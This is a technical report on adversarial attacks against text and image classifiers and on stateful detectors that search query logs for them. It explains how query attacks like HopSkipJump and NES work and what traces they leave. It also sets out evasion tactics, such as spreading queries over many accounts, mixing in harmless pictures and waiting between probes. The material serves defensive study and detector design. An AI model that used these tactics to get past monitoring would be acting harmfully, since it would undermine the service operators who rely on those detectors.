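Jin and colleagues had two native speakers per task judge their examples. For 100 one-sentence reviews, the judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time. They rated the similarity of the two versions at 0.91 on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar).

Morris and colleagues suspected that people call two sentences similar if only a few words differ, even when the meaning has changed. They therefore asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and another synonym attack averaged 2.70. For example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the original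 as positive and the altered version as negative, and many people would also read the altered version as negative.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest of these tests, reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They showed 378 people reviews altered by nine word attacks, mixed with an equal number of originals. Participants chose the official label for 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The researchers conclude that the attacks changed the class that readers perceived in 28.14% of the altered texts. But readers also disagreed with the official label on 11.22% of the originals, so the alterations probably account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

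People's accuracy also varied widely between attacks. For two of the nine, they chose the right label only 55.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing between positive and negative. For TextFooler, they did so 85.9% of the time, which is not significantly different from their accuracy on the original reviews. Its altered reviews mostly keep their sentiment, even if their exact meaning changes. Such changes matter more in other tasks. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that human accuracy fell to 71.5% when TextFooler altered pairs of questions and people judged whether the two meant the same. Most of the errors came from poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".

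Altering a text without changing its correct label is easier than making the result sound natural. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts (61.5% for TextFooler) and 21.43% of the originals. With equal numbers of altered and original texts, this means people judged correctly about 70% of the time. Morris and colleagues had found almost the same accuracy, 69.2%, in their own test of TextFooler. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports that in one setting TextFooler's sentences read slightly more fluently than the originals, but its judges rated how natural the sentences were, not whether a computer had altered them.

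The figure of 60.33% may be too high for typical attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across levels of alteration, which for most attacks went up to 40% of the words. TextFooler usually changes a much smaller share, and they found that suspicion rose with the number of words changed. The participants had also just read a description of computer-altered text, so they were looking for it.

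### How stricter checks change the results

Attack success rates are too high if many "successful" attacks change the meaning of the text. To measure by how much, Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but required replacement words and whole sentences to be much closer to the originals, using thresholds set with the help of human judges. They also added a grammar checker. The table shows how often each version fooled BERT and how well people thought its altered texts preserved the original meaning.

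| Texts | Success, original checks | Success, stricter checks | Meaning rating, original checks | Meaning rating, stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |

With the stricter version of the attack, the success rate on two datasets of sentence pairs fell from about 95% to 7.2% on one and 14.8% on the other. People identified the altered texts with 58.8% accuracy, down from 69.2%.

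The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in success rate. Removing it brought the rate back up to between 52.9% and 87.1%, while removing the grammar checker added less than two percentage points. Under the strict rules, a more thorough search with a genetic algorithm fooled BERT on 12.0% of the one-sentence reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, but used more than 160 times as many queries. The gain was small, apparently because few suitable synonyms exist.

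Ebrahimi and colleagues had also found few adversarial examples in 2017, when they adapted their method to whole words and allowed only close synonyms. They found them for 41 film reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That conclusion is fair for the attacks they tested, but the automatic thresholds probably also reject some replacements that people would accept. Attackers can also use paraphrases, misspellings or look-alike characters, which the strict synonym rules do not cover. A low success rate per text offers limited protection against someone with many texts. If a spammer had 20 drafts, each with an independent 10% chance of passing the filter, the chance of at least one getting through would be 88%.

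### More recent language models

The results for BERT do not measure the robustness of the much larger language models that some services now use as classifiers or moderators. Those models have different tokenizers and far more training data, including much misspelled text, and they often receive the labels in written instructions. They may therefore recover the original words from character edits that defeated older classifiers, but this needs to be tested.

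Several recent experiments test models against something easier to withstand than an attack. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) runs controlled tests of how language models cope with typos, shuffled letters and invisible characters inserted between the visible ones, which break words into many tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares six kinds of edits, including keyboard typos and synonyms, and traces their effects inside the models, since two edits can change the output in similar ways while disrupting different parts of the computation. The text experiment in *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses edits chosen in advance.

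Good results on such tests would be weak evidence of security. In TextFooler's random-word control, BERT stayed mostly accurate on texts where a directed search made it fail with the same number of changes. The same gap could exist in larger models.

In 2026, Salman and colleagues tested spam filtering by three messaging apps, three online services and a set of openly available models, many of them related to BERT. All were vulnerable to altered messages. To keep the messages useful to a spammer, the edits changed at most one character in a common spam word and did not touch links or phone numbers, which have to keep working.

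They also trained their own filters on altered messages. This made the filters more robust to the edits they had seen and to similar ones, but much less so to look-alike letters left out of the training, since learning to handle dropped letters doesn't teach a filter about Cyrillic code points. Salman and colleagues got better results by combining models with different tokenizers and treating a message as spam if any one of them flagged it, though this also caused more false alarms.

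### Benchmark sentences and real traffic

In most of these experiments, researchers start with short English texts that the model classifies correctly and search for edits that make it fail. The results can show that a model has a weakness and which edits expose it, but not how often anyone uses such edits, because the researchers made all the altered texts themselves.

Accuracy on unaltered benchmark text is also a poor guide to performance in use. Salman and colleagues note that published spam classifiers often catch more than 99% of spam and flag less than 1% of legitimate messages. On unaltered messages, the apps they tested caught between 72.6% and 92.0% of spam and flagged 4% to 13% of legitimate messages. One online service missed 85% of the spam, so spammers would rarely need adversarial examples to get past it, and another flagged 65% of the legitimate messages. The services were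 designed for email or general text, which may explain some of these errors.

Salman and colleagues sent their messages from a new SIM card so that the sender's history would not affect the result. Real filters can also use that history, so a phone network can block a sender with a bad reputation however well the wording is disguised.

Ordinary traffic also contains many of the same edits. *How Perturbations Propagate* points out that text in deployed systems usually contains typos or errors from scanning software. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate parts of a word, and another invisible character joins the symbols that make up many emoji. A misspelled or oddly encoded message in a log is therefore weak evidence of an attack. A Cyrillic letter inside an English word is more suspicious, though it could come from someone who switches between keyboards.

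## How probing a model through its interface works and what it leaves in the log

Someone who can use a model only through an online service has to infer from its outputs how each pixel value affects the result. A label shows which side of the decision boundary a picture lies on, but not the distance or direction to the boundary. A change in a score measures the slope in one direction, and a 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 independent directions.

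An attacker learns from either kind of answer mainly by comparing it with the answers for nearly identical pictures. If two unrelated photographs get different scores, any of their thousands of differences could be the reason. The attacker therefore has to send many similar pictures, which makes probing visible in an inference log.

### How much an answer reveals

Finding a point on the decision boundary takes few queries. Suppose the attacker has one photograph that the model labels "cat" and another that it labels "dog". Every point on the straight line between them is a blend of the two, and the label changes somewhere along the line. Querying the midpoint shows which half contains a change, and each further query halves the remaining stretch. After ten queries, the stretch is about a thousandth of the line's length.

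Estimating the gradient takes many more. An attacker can add a faint random pattern to the picture, note how much a score changes, and repeat this with B different patterns. Averaging the patterns, each weighted by the change it produced, gives an estimate of the gradient. If the picture has n values and the model is nearly linear around it, a step along this estimate changes the score by roughly

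1 / √(1 + n/B)

of what an equally long step along the true gradient would achieve. With 100 patterns and 3,072 values, the fraction is 18%. Reaching 50% takes about 1,000 patterns, or 50,000 for a picture with 150,528 values. Attackers usually settle for a rough estimate, take a small step and estimate again from the new position.

With labels alone, the attacker can only count each pattern as a plus or a minus. For a picture exactly on the boundary, this replaces n in the formula with about 1.57n, so 100 patterns still give 14%, and a label is nearly as informative as a score. Far from the boundary, all 100 labels are the same, so averaging them gives the attacker no information. Many label-only attacks therefore spend most of their queries at the boundary, where the top two scores are almost equal.

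### Estimating the gradient

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses natural evolutionary strategies (NES), a search method that samples many small variations around one point. The attack queries the model with two versions of the current picture, one with a random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted. If adding the pattern raises the probability of the wrong label, subtracting it usually lowers that probability. The attack estimates a gradient from a batch of such pairs, moves the picture a short way along it while staying within the perturbation budget, and then samples another batch around the new picture.

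When the service returns all the scores, the search can start from the original picture. The log then contains a long run of near-duplicates that mostly get the right label, but that label's lead over the others shrinks as the run goes on. The pictures' distance from the original grows from zero, and the label may change only near the end.

When the service returns only labels, NES replaces the score with the share of randomly altered copies of each sample that get the wanted label, which multiplies the number of queries. This version starts from a picture that already has the wanted label and moves towards the original. Starting from the original would usually fail because none of the copies would get the wanted label, so every share would be zero and there would be no differences to compare.

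In targeted attacks on an ImageNet model, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries when the model returned all its scores, 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its probability, and 2.7 million when it returned only labels.

### Following the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which uses only the label the model returns. The attack starts with a picture that the model already labels differently from the original, either random noise or a photograph of another class, and gradually makes it more like the original. In each round, it first tries a small random step that keeps the distance to the original unchanged. If the label is still different, it tries a small step towards the original and keeps the result only if the label remains different.

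Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. The attack adjusts its step size to stay near that share, so right and wrong labels alternate throughout the search. Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and gradually changed it towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, but the model still labelled the picture "Dalmatian".

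The Boundary Attack makes little use of its failed steps. HopSkipJump, introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), uses both successes and failures to estimate the gradient. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the method to models whose answers vary at random, describes HopSkipJump as a cycle of three operations. The attack searches the line towards the original input for a point on the boundary, sends a burst of small variations around that point to estimate the gradient, and takes a step along the estimate. The bursts grow longer as the attack proceeds. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) reports that HopSkipJump uses about 96% of its queries to estimate gradients and the other 4% to search along a line.

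Some label-only attacks do not stay on the boundary. *Triangle Attack* (2021) reports that returning the picture to the boundary after each round took more queries than it was worth, and that the success rate fell as the attack used more queries for this step. An attack that skips the step should leave fewer near ties in the log.

### A constructed log

The invented log below shows 11 of the 5,000 requests that account 20417 sent on one afternoon. Query 1,000, at 14:03:22, is the record used earlier to illustrate what a log contains. The attacker has a photograph of a cat, wants the model to label it "dog", and uses a method like HopSkipJump. The pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and the service returns only labels but logs the scores. The last column gives each picture's L2 distance from the cat photograph, which an analyst would have to calculate from stored pictures or estimate from compact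 encodings.

| Query | Time (UTC) | Label | Top two scores | Distance to query 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:02 | cat | cat 0.97, dog 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 14:00:02 | dog | dog 0.98, cat 0.01 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 14:00:02 | cat | cat 0.71, dog 0.26 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 14:00:03 | dog | dog 0.66, cat 0.31 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 14:00:03 | cat | cat 0.56, dog 0.41 | 11.9 |
| 6 | 14:00:03 | dog | dog 0.52, cat 0.45 | 13.1 |
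| 15 | 14:00:05 | dog | dog 0.49, cat 0.48 | 12.6 |
| 16 | 14:00:05 | cat | cat 0.49, dog 0.48 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 14:03:22 | cat | cat 0.51, dog 0.48 | 2.5 |
| 1,001 | 14:03:22 | dog | dog 0.50, cat 0.49 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 14:16:42 | dog | dog 0.50, cat 0.49 | 0.4 |

In queries 1 and 2, the attacker checks that the model correctly classifies the cat and a photograph of a dog. In queries 3 to 14, the attacker searches along the line between the two photographs. The label changes back and forth while the top label's lead falls from 97 percentage points to about one.

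The first burst begins at query 15. Its pictures are slight variations of the same blend, so they are all about 12.6 from the cat photograph, and the model gives each label to roughly half of them. The attack then takes a step, searches for the boundary again and starts another burst around a new centre, closer to the cat photograph.

The distances at queries 1,000 and 5,000 are close to the medians that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured for targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. At the final distance of 0.4, each pixel value has typically changed by about two brightness steps. The image in query 5,000 therefore looks like the cat in query 1, but the model labels it "dog".

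Few of these records would stand out alone. The evidence is the combination of a near-duplicate cluster with alternating labels, top two scores that converge, bursts of queries around successive centres, and a shrinking distance to one image. An attacker who already knows that the model recognises the cat can leave out query 1, so the original photograph may be missing from the log. In that case, an analyst can measure the distances from the last query, which is nearly identical to the photograph.

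### Distances and directions between queries

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) compared the distances between consecutive attack queries with those between 2,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. On average, the consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together. But random pairs usually show different subjects, whereas real customers may send successive video frames or the same photograph twice, so the difference in distance between attack queries and ordinary traffic is likely to be smaller for some services.

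The direction of the changes between queries also helps to identify an attack. Park and colleagues subtract each query from the next and calculate the cosine of the angle between successive differences. Suppose three queries in a burst add random patterns u₁, u₂ and u₃ to the same centre. The differences are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In thousands of dimensions, such patterns are almost equally long and nearly at right angles to one another. The differences share only u₂, with opposite signs, so their cosine is close to −0.5. During a search along a line, each difference points forwards or backwards along that line, so the cosine is 1 or −1. The paired patterns in NES give about −0.71.

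Park and colleagues found peaks at these values in the query sequences of HopSkipJump and NES. By the same algebra, unrelated photographs should also average about −0.5, so that value alone is weak evidence of an attack. But the values for ordinary photographs were widely spread, while the attacks produced narrow peaks.

Near-duplicate queries can also come from harmless sources, such as a security camera that sends a still every second. Lee and colleagues argue that the order of the scores helps distinguish these from attacks. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to shift over time, whereas Lee and colleagues expect no such trend in ordinary camera stills. This is plausible for an empty car park, but if a dog walks towards the camera, the score for "dog" may also rise steadily from frame to frame.

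A company testing its own model for robustness would leave the same trace as an attacker, so the log can show that someone searched for an adversarial example but not their reason for doing so.

### How many queries an attack takes

In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner ran two targeted, label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ budget of 0.05. The Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries and NES averaged 325,200. The table compares these averages with medians from Li and colleagues, who stopped each attack after 100,000 queries.

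| Attack | Service returns | CIFAR-10, Chen, Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues | ImageNet, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | Not tested | 1,961 | 10,213 |
| NES | Label only | 325,200 | 6,447 | Over 100,000 |
| Boundary Attack | Label only | 14,720 | 2,076 | 69,509 |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | Not tested | 957 | 12,625 |

The two CIFAR-10 results for label-only NES differ by a factor of 50 on the same budget. Differences in the networks, the attack's settings and the choice of average or median could all contribute. For the Boundary Attack, Li and colleagues also measured distance by L2 instead of L∞. So a published query count is a poor guide to how many queries another attacker will need.

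Untargeted attacks need fewer queries than targeted ones because any wrong label counts as success. In tests by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, about 70% of untargeted HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were within a perturbation budget of 8/255 after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that rate.

More recently, Park and colleagues limited untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network to 5,000 queries. HopSkipJump succeeded on 99.5% of the pictures, score-based NES on 98.4% and the Boundary Attack on 50.9%. The limit on the perturbation was generous. Its L2 norm could be up to a tenth of the picture's, which is roughly 13 brightness steps per value for a picture of medium brightness.

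Even attacks that need many queries can finish quickly. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, the Boundary Attack's 14,720 queries would take about eight minutes and NES's 325,200 about three hours. Ilyas and colleagues reported that another provider, Clarifai, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, the two attacks would cost about $29 and $775.

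### Probing with text

A search for an adversarial text typically leaves many copies of the same text in the log, with a few words changed in each. Li and colleagues measured only images, but this pattern follows from how word attacks work. If TextFooler attacked the earlier example, "A slow but charming film", the log would contain the full sentence, then five versions with one word missing, then versions with different synonyms for "charming", ending with the one that changes the label. A 215-word review would produce 215 versions with one word missing before the first synonym was tried.

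An analyst can compare text requests by counting the words they share, since pixel distances don't apply to text. To catch misspellings and look-alike letters, the analyst also needs to compare characters. If a service cleans up unusual characters before storing the text, the log will show exact repeats instead of variants.

Many harmless texts also follow templates. Delivery notices may differ only in a name and a parcel number, but those details are usually in fixed places and should seldom affect the label. In a word-by-word attack, the changes move through the sentence, and the replacements are often synonyms. It is harder to tell an attacker from a shop owner who rewords a newsletter until a spam filter accepts it, because both change words, check the label and stop when they get the label they want.

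### Several accounts and long pauses

An attacker can make the trace less obvious by splitting the queries among many accounts. If 200 accounts share the Boundary Attack's 14,720 queries equally, each sends about 74, and with 5,000 accounts each sends about three. Someone who examines each account separately may miss the bursts and the shrinking distance. But the pictures are still near-duplicates, so comparing requests across all the accounts can group them together again.

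Lee and colleagues add that attackers may mix their probes with ordinary pictures. This lowers the share of suspicious requests and interrupts the sequence of differences that Park and colleagues analyse, but does not make the probes less similar to each other.

An attacker can also spread the probes farther apart. Chen, Carlini and Wagner found that NES still worked reasonably well when it sampled from a region 64 times as wide, which raised the average distance from a query to its 50 nearest neighbours from 0.032 to 2.32. The queries were still unusually close together. In ordinary CIFAR-10 data, only about one picture in 1,000 had an average distance below 5.07 by the same measure.

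Long pauses between queries help an attacker if the service deletes old records. Li and colleagues tested attacks on a service that rejects any query resembling an earlier one. Their attacker waits after each rejection until the service clears its records. If the service clears them once a day, a HopSkipJump attack on a CIFAR-10 network would take 1,092 days on average, at about one query a day. A label-only NES attack would take 180 years.

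These delays occur only if the service rejects queries. If it only logs them, an attacker could send 40 a day and complete 14,720 in about a year. A service that deleted its log daily would never hold more than 40 of the probes at once, while one that kept its records for the whole period would have the complete cluster.

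## Trials of detectors that search the query history

A stateful detector compares each request with earlier ones. To test one, researchers run published attacks against a model, mix in harmless requests and count how many requests of each kind the detector flags. The attack traffic is fairly realistic, since real attackers can run the same programs. The harmless traffic usually comes from image collections made for training and testing models, where near-duplicates may be much rarer than in the requests a service's customers send.

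### Distance to the nearest earlier queries

In 2019, Chen and colleagues designed a detector that keeps a separate query history for each account. It uses a small neural network to turn every picture into a list of 256 numbers. They trained the network to give similar lists to a picture and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and different lists to different pictures. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query and clears the account's history, and the service can close the account.

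Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if one customer sent them all in random order. The false positive rate of 0.1% is therefore a setting based on CIFAR-10 and gives little indication of how often the detector would flag real customers' queries. The detector tolerates occasional repeats because it averages over 50 neighbours, and one identical earlier picture barely lowers that average. However, it cannot flag anything until an account has sent 51 queries.

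Both attacks in the trial eventually succeeded every time, but they set off many alarms. The Boundary Attack triggered 288 detections in an average of 14,720 queries, and NES triggered 6,377 in 325,200, which is about one detection per 51 queries in each case. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, explain that this is the highest rate the design allows, because the detector needs 50 new queries after each alarm before it can judge another query.

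The attacks still succeeded because the trial let the attacker continue from a new account after every alarm. Chen and colleagues treat the number of detections as the number of accounts an attacker would have to open. If an account cost a dollar, the accounts for the Boundary Attack would cost $288, about ten times as much as its queries at the Clarifai price quoted earlier.

The trained network makes the detector harder to avoid. Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who rotated, shifted or otherwise changed each picture before sending it, and these attacks still triggered at least a hundred detections on average. When the changes were larger, the detector made six to eight times as many detections as a version that measured plain L2 distance between pictures.

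Li and colleagues object that attackers can easily open new accounts. In one attack they traced, the attacker switched accounts after every alarm and received answers to 322 of 328 queries. An attacker who sent only 30 queries from each account would never trigger an alarm. Keeping one history for all accounts would solve this problem but make the search slow. With a million stored CIFAR-10 queries, comparing a new query with the history took 12 seconds, while classifying the picture took 0.05 seconds.

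### Matching fragments across all accounts

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues built, keeps a single history and ignores who sent each query. It processes a 32-by-32 colour picture in five steps:

1. It adds a secret random pattern, the same for every picture, and sorts the resulting brightness values into bins 50 steps wide.
2. It slides a window of 20 values along the picture, one value at a time, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
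3. It turns each window into a code with a cryptographic hash function, so that any change inside the window produces an unrelated code.
4. It keeps the 50 highest codes as the picture's fingerprint.
5. It flags the picture if more than 25 of these codes also appear in the fingerprint of any one earlier picture.

Suppose two queries differ by one brightness step in every value. Each value then has about a 1 in 50 chance of changing bins, so a window of 20 values has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of staying the same. About 33 of the 50 codes should match, which is enough to flag the query. Two unrelated photographs share almost no codes. The detector can look up each code directly, so the search takes about the same time however long the history is. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes.

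The final version of the Blacklight paper, published at the USENIX Security conference, reports trials of eight attacks on four image-recognition tasks. Blacklight detected every attack, after an average of 2 to 8 queries for seven of them and 18 to 42 for the Boundary Attack, which approaches its target picture more slowly. It flagged more than 96% of the queries in the seven faster attacks. For the Boundary Attack, it flagged about 64% of queries on three of the tasks and 95% on ImageNet.

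Li and colleagues recommend rejecting flagged queries instead of closing the accounts that sent them. Under this rule, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries, because the attacker received too few answers to make progress. A false alarm also does less harm, since the customer loses only one answer.

A version of the method for text replaces each word with its embedding and hashes short runs of the resulting numbers. On film reviews, it flagged TextFooler and two similar attacks at the second query on average, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

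### Chains of queries

A detector that compares a query only with its closest match does not use the rest of the history. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) link each new query to the most similar earlier ones, forming a graph. An attack's successive bursts of queries appear in the graph as a chain of star-shaped groups, while unrelated photographs produce only scattered links.

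The detector first discards queries that are not very similar to their neighbours, then uses a graph neural network to classify the shape of the remaining graph. The paper reports a false positive rate of 0.04% when attack queries were mixed with a lot of unrelated traffic. Shape could also help distinguish attacks from harmless near-duplicates, such as video frames. Each frame is usually most similar to the one before it, so a video should form a line with few stars.

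### Angles between successive changes

Park and colleagues' detector looks for the peaks they found in the cosines between successive changes, near −0.5 for HopSkipJump and −0.71 for NES. A short calculation gives both values. Let L be the length of each of the attacker's random patterns uᵢ. The patterns are almost at right angles, so the dot product of two different patterns, uᵢ · uⱼ, is close to zero, while uᵢ · uᵢ = L².

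In a HopSkipJump burst, the queries are x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where x is the current picture. Multiplying the two successive changes gives

(u₂ − u₁) · (u₃ − u₂) = u₂·u₃ − u₂·u₂ − u₁·u₃ + u₁·u₂ ≈ −L².

Each change combines two patterns at right angles, so its length is √2 L by Pythagoras's theorem. The cosine is the product divided by both lengths:

−L² / (√2 L × √2 L) = −0.5.

With the paired patterns of NES, the queries are x + u₁, x − u₁ and x + u₂. The changes are −2u₁ and u₁ + u₂. Their product is about −2L² and their lengths are 2L and √2 L, which gives

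−2L² / (2L × √2 L) = −0.707.

The picture x cancels out of both calculations, so the same values should appear regardless of the attacker's picture or the service's model. Park and colleagues count how often each cosine occurs among the last 256 and pass the counts to a small neural network. Trained on CIFAR-10 attacks, the network detected each of the six attacks at least 99.4% of the time on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In their tests on CIFAR-10, it flagged the Boundary Attack 99.98% of the time, compared with 24% for Blacklight.

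The method needs one attacker's queries in their original order. When the attacker inserted two harmless pictures for every attack query, the detection rate fell to about 80%, and with ten per query, it fell to zero. Requests from other customers would interrupt the sequence in the same way unless the service first separated requests by account.

Park and colleagues therefore added a filter that removes any picture unlike all of the previous 100 queries. With ten harmless pictures for each attack query, the filter raised the detection rate back above 99%. But a service that receives 10 million queries a day gets 100 in less than a second, so the filter would need a much longer query history there, or a separate one for each account.

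### The order of the scores

The detector that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 first groups similar pictures using fragments, much as Blacklight does. Once a group has 15 queries, it takes the label the model gave to the first one and lists that label's score for every picture in the group. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether the order of a series is unlikely to be random. For n scores, the test calculates

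Q = n(n + 2) × (r₁² / (n − 1) + r₂² / (n − 2) + …),

where r₁ is the correlation between each score and the one before it, r₂ the correlation with the score two places earlier, and so on. Suppose there are 15 scores and the test uses only r₁. If r₁ is 0.2, Q is about 0.7, which random ordering would exceed 39% of the time. If r₁ is 0.8, Q is about 11.7, which random ordering would exceed less than once in 1,000. The detector flags a group if this probability is below 2.5%.

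In the main trial, Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of an attack with 5,000 test photographs and 2,000 stills from cameras. They report that the new detector had an average false positive rate of 0.06 on ImageNet, against 0.42 for Blacklight with its standard settings. When they tuned Blacklight to this traffic, its false positive rate fell to 0.00, but it then detected only 54% of the attack queries, while the new detector found nearly all of them.

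The figure of 0.42 is hard to interpret. The paper defines the false positive rate for this trial as the share of flagged queries that are harmless, and the detection rate as the share that belong to an attack. Those shares would have to add up to 1, but Blacklight's averages are 0.42 and 0.91. If 0.42 is instead the share of harmless queries that were flagged, as is usual, Blacklight flagged about 2,940 of the 7,000 harmless pictures. Even if it flagged every camera still, it must also have flagged about 940 of the ordinary photographs, or nearly a fifth. Li and colleagues found a rate of only 0.37% on ImageNet photographs.

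The main trial also shuffled the camera stills, which removes any trend in their scores and makes them easier to tell from an attack. A second trial is more convincing because it kept the stills in order, in sequences of 50. The new detector flagged none of the harmless sequences, while Blacklight flagged all of those made up of very similar pictures.

### Video, retries, bursts and templates

Park and colleagues tested Blacklight and their own detector without the added filter on several kinds of harmless pictures. The table gives the false positive rates.

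| Harmless pictures | Blacklight | Angle detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shuffled | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, shuffled | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 0.00% |
| Infrared pictures taken from the air at night | 16.92% | 1.29% |
| Heads cut from successive film frames | 25.47% | 17.99% |

Blacklight's false positive rate on film frames was about 160 times its rate on shuffled ImageNet photographs, so the rate depends on the traffic as much as on the detector. Li and colleagues had measured a rate of only 1.74% for Blacklight on frames from YouTube videos of faces. The film and YouTube frames may differ in the time between frames and in how much the people move.

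Some similarity measures do much worse on video. Li and colleagues also tried a standard image fingerprint designed to recognise edited copies of a picture, and it flagged 67% of the YouTube frames. Blacklight's codes change much more easily, so two frames match only if large parts are almost identical.

An app may resend a picture after a lost connection, and Blacklight would flag the second copy because all 50 codes match. Li and colleagues removed identical pictures before testing, including 33,227 of 587,137 video frames. If they had kept these frames, the false positive rate on video would have been about 7.3%.

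A service can solve most of this problem by ignoring exact repeats, which give an attacker no new information if the model always returns the same answer to the same input. This does not work when an app compresses the photograph again before each attempt, because the copies then differ slightly.

Uploading a burst of ten phone photographs is unlikely to trigger the detector that averages over 50 neighbours. Blacklight could flag the second photograph, though a slight hand movement shifts the edges and changes many of the codes. Li and colleagues' closest test used 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search words, and the false positive rate ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". Most of those photographs presumably came from different photographers, so the test is only a rough guide to bursts.

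Blacklight may flag legitimate images that share a template. An online shop may photograph every product against the same white background, and an insurer may upload thousands of scans of the same form. If more than half of the windows in two images are identical, about half or more of their 50 codes should match, which is roughly Blacklight's threshold. Li and colleagues had this problem with handwritten digits, which are mostly black, so they lengthened the window from 20 to 50 values.

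The order of the scores should distinguish most product photographs from an attack, since one product's score is mostly unrelated to the next. This may fail if the shop uploads all its shoes and then all its bags, because the score for "shoe" would be high for the shoes and low for the bags, and the Ljung–Box test would find a strong correlation. For text, the rate of 0.49% comes from film reviews that people wrote individually, so it is weak evidence for the rate on delivery notices or password reminders.

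### How many alarms a service would get

Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector will flag 10,000 harmless queries every day. On a day when someone completes a Boundary Attack, the attack adds 288 flags, so about one flag in 36 comes from the attack. On most days there may be no attack.

If the service refuses to answer flagged queries, 10,000 refusals among 10 million requests may be tolerable. But closing an account for every flag would drive away thousands of customers, and having staff examine 10,000 cases a day would be expensive.

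Grouping the flags by account helps a great deal when the false ones are spread evenly. Suppose 100,000 customers each send 100 queries a day. The average customer then gets 0.1 false flags. By chance, about 90,500 customers get none, 9,050 get one and 470 get two or more. Fewer than one customer in 10 million would get five or more. A service that investigates only accounts with at least five flags would find the attacker, who has 288, and almost nobody else.

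However, false flags are unlikely to be spread evenly across accounts. A security camera that sends one still per second makes 86,400 requests a day. If the detector flags 18% of them, the rate for film frames in the table, the camera's account gets about 15,500 flags, more than 50 times as many as the attacker's. The service could exempt known cameras, but an attacker might then pose as one.

Grouping by account also fails when the attacker uses many accounts. If 200 accounts share the Boundary Attack equally, each triggers only one flag from Chen and colleagues' detector and looks no different from the 9,050 customers with a single false flag. With 5,000 accounts, none reaches 51 queries, so the detector flags nothing.

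In that case, grouping the queries into near-duplicate clusters makes more sense. An analyst can then check how many accounts contributed to each cluster and how often the label changed. A camera's stills come from one account and mostly keep their label. A popular picture comes from thousands of accounts, but it should keep its label too. A cluster that comes from many accounts and constantly switches between two labels is much more suspicious.

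The false positive rate may also rise as the history grows, because each new picture can match more earlier ones. Blacklight flagged 0.16% of 10,000 ImageNet photographs in the trial by Park and colleagues and 0.37% of a million in the trial by Li and colleagues, who did not clear the history during the test. Other differences between the two samples could also explain the gap. At 0.37%, the service with 10 million daily queries would get 37,000 false flags a day.

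### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

Every similarity-based detector needs a threshold, and a looser one catches attack queries that are farther apart but also flags more harmless pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows how this trade-off limits detection, starting with a model simple enough to calculate by hand.

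In one dimension, each input is a single number. Every harmless input belongs to a different whole number and usually lies close to it. The detector rounds each input to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier input rounded to the same one. A false positive happens when a harmless input strays more than 0.5 from its own number and rounds to a neighbour's. The attacker starts with a harmless input and adds random noise with a standard deviation of β. The detector misses the new query if the noise carries it into another bin. Its detection rate is at most

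1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false positive rate),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The part containing Φ is the probability that the noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction.

| Attacker's noise, β | Highest detection rate with 0.1% false positives | Highest detection rate with 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
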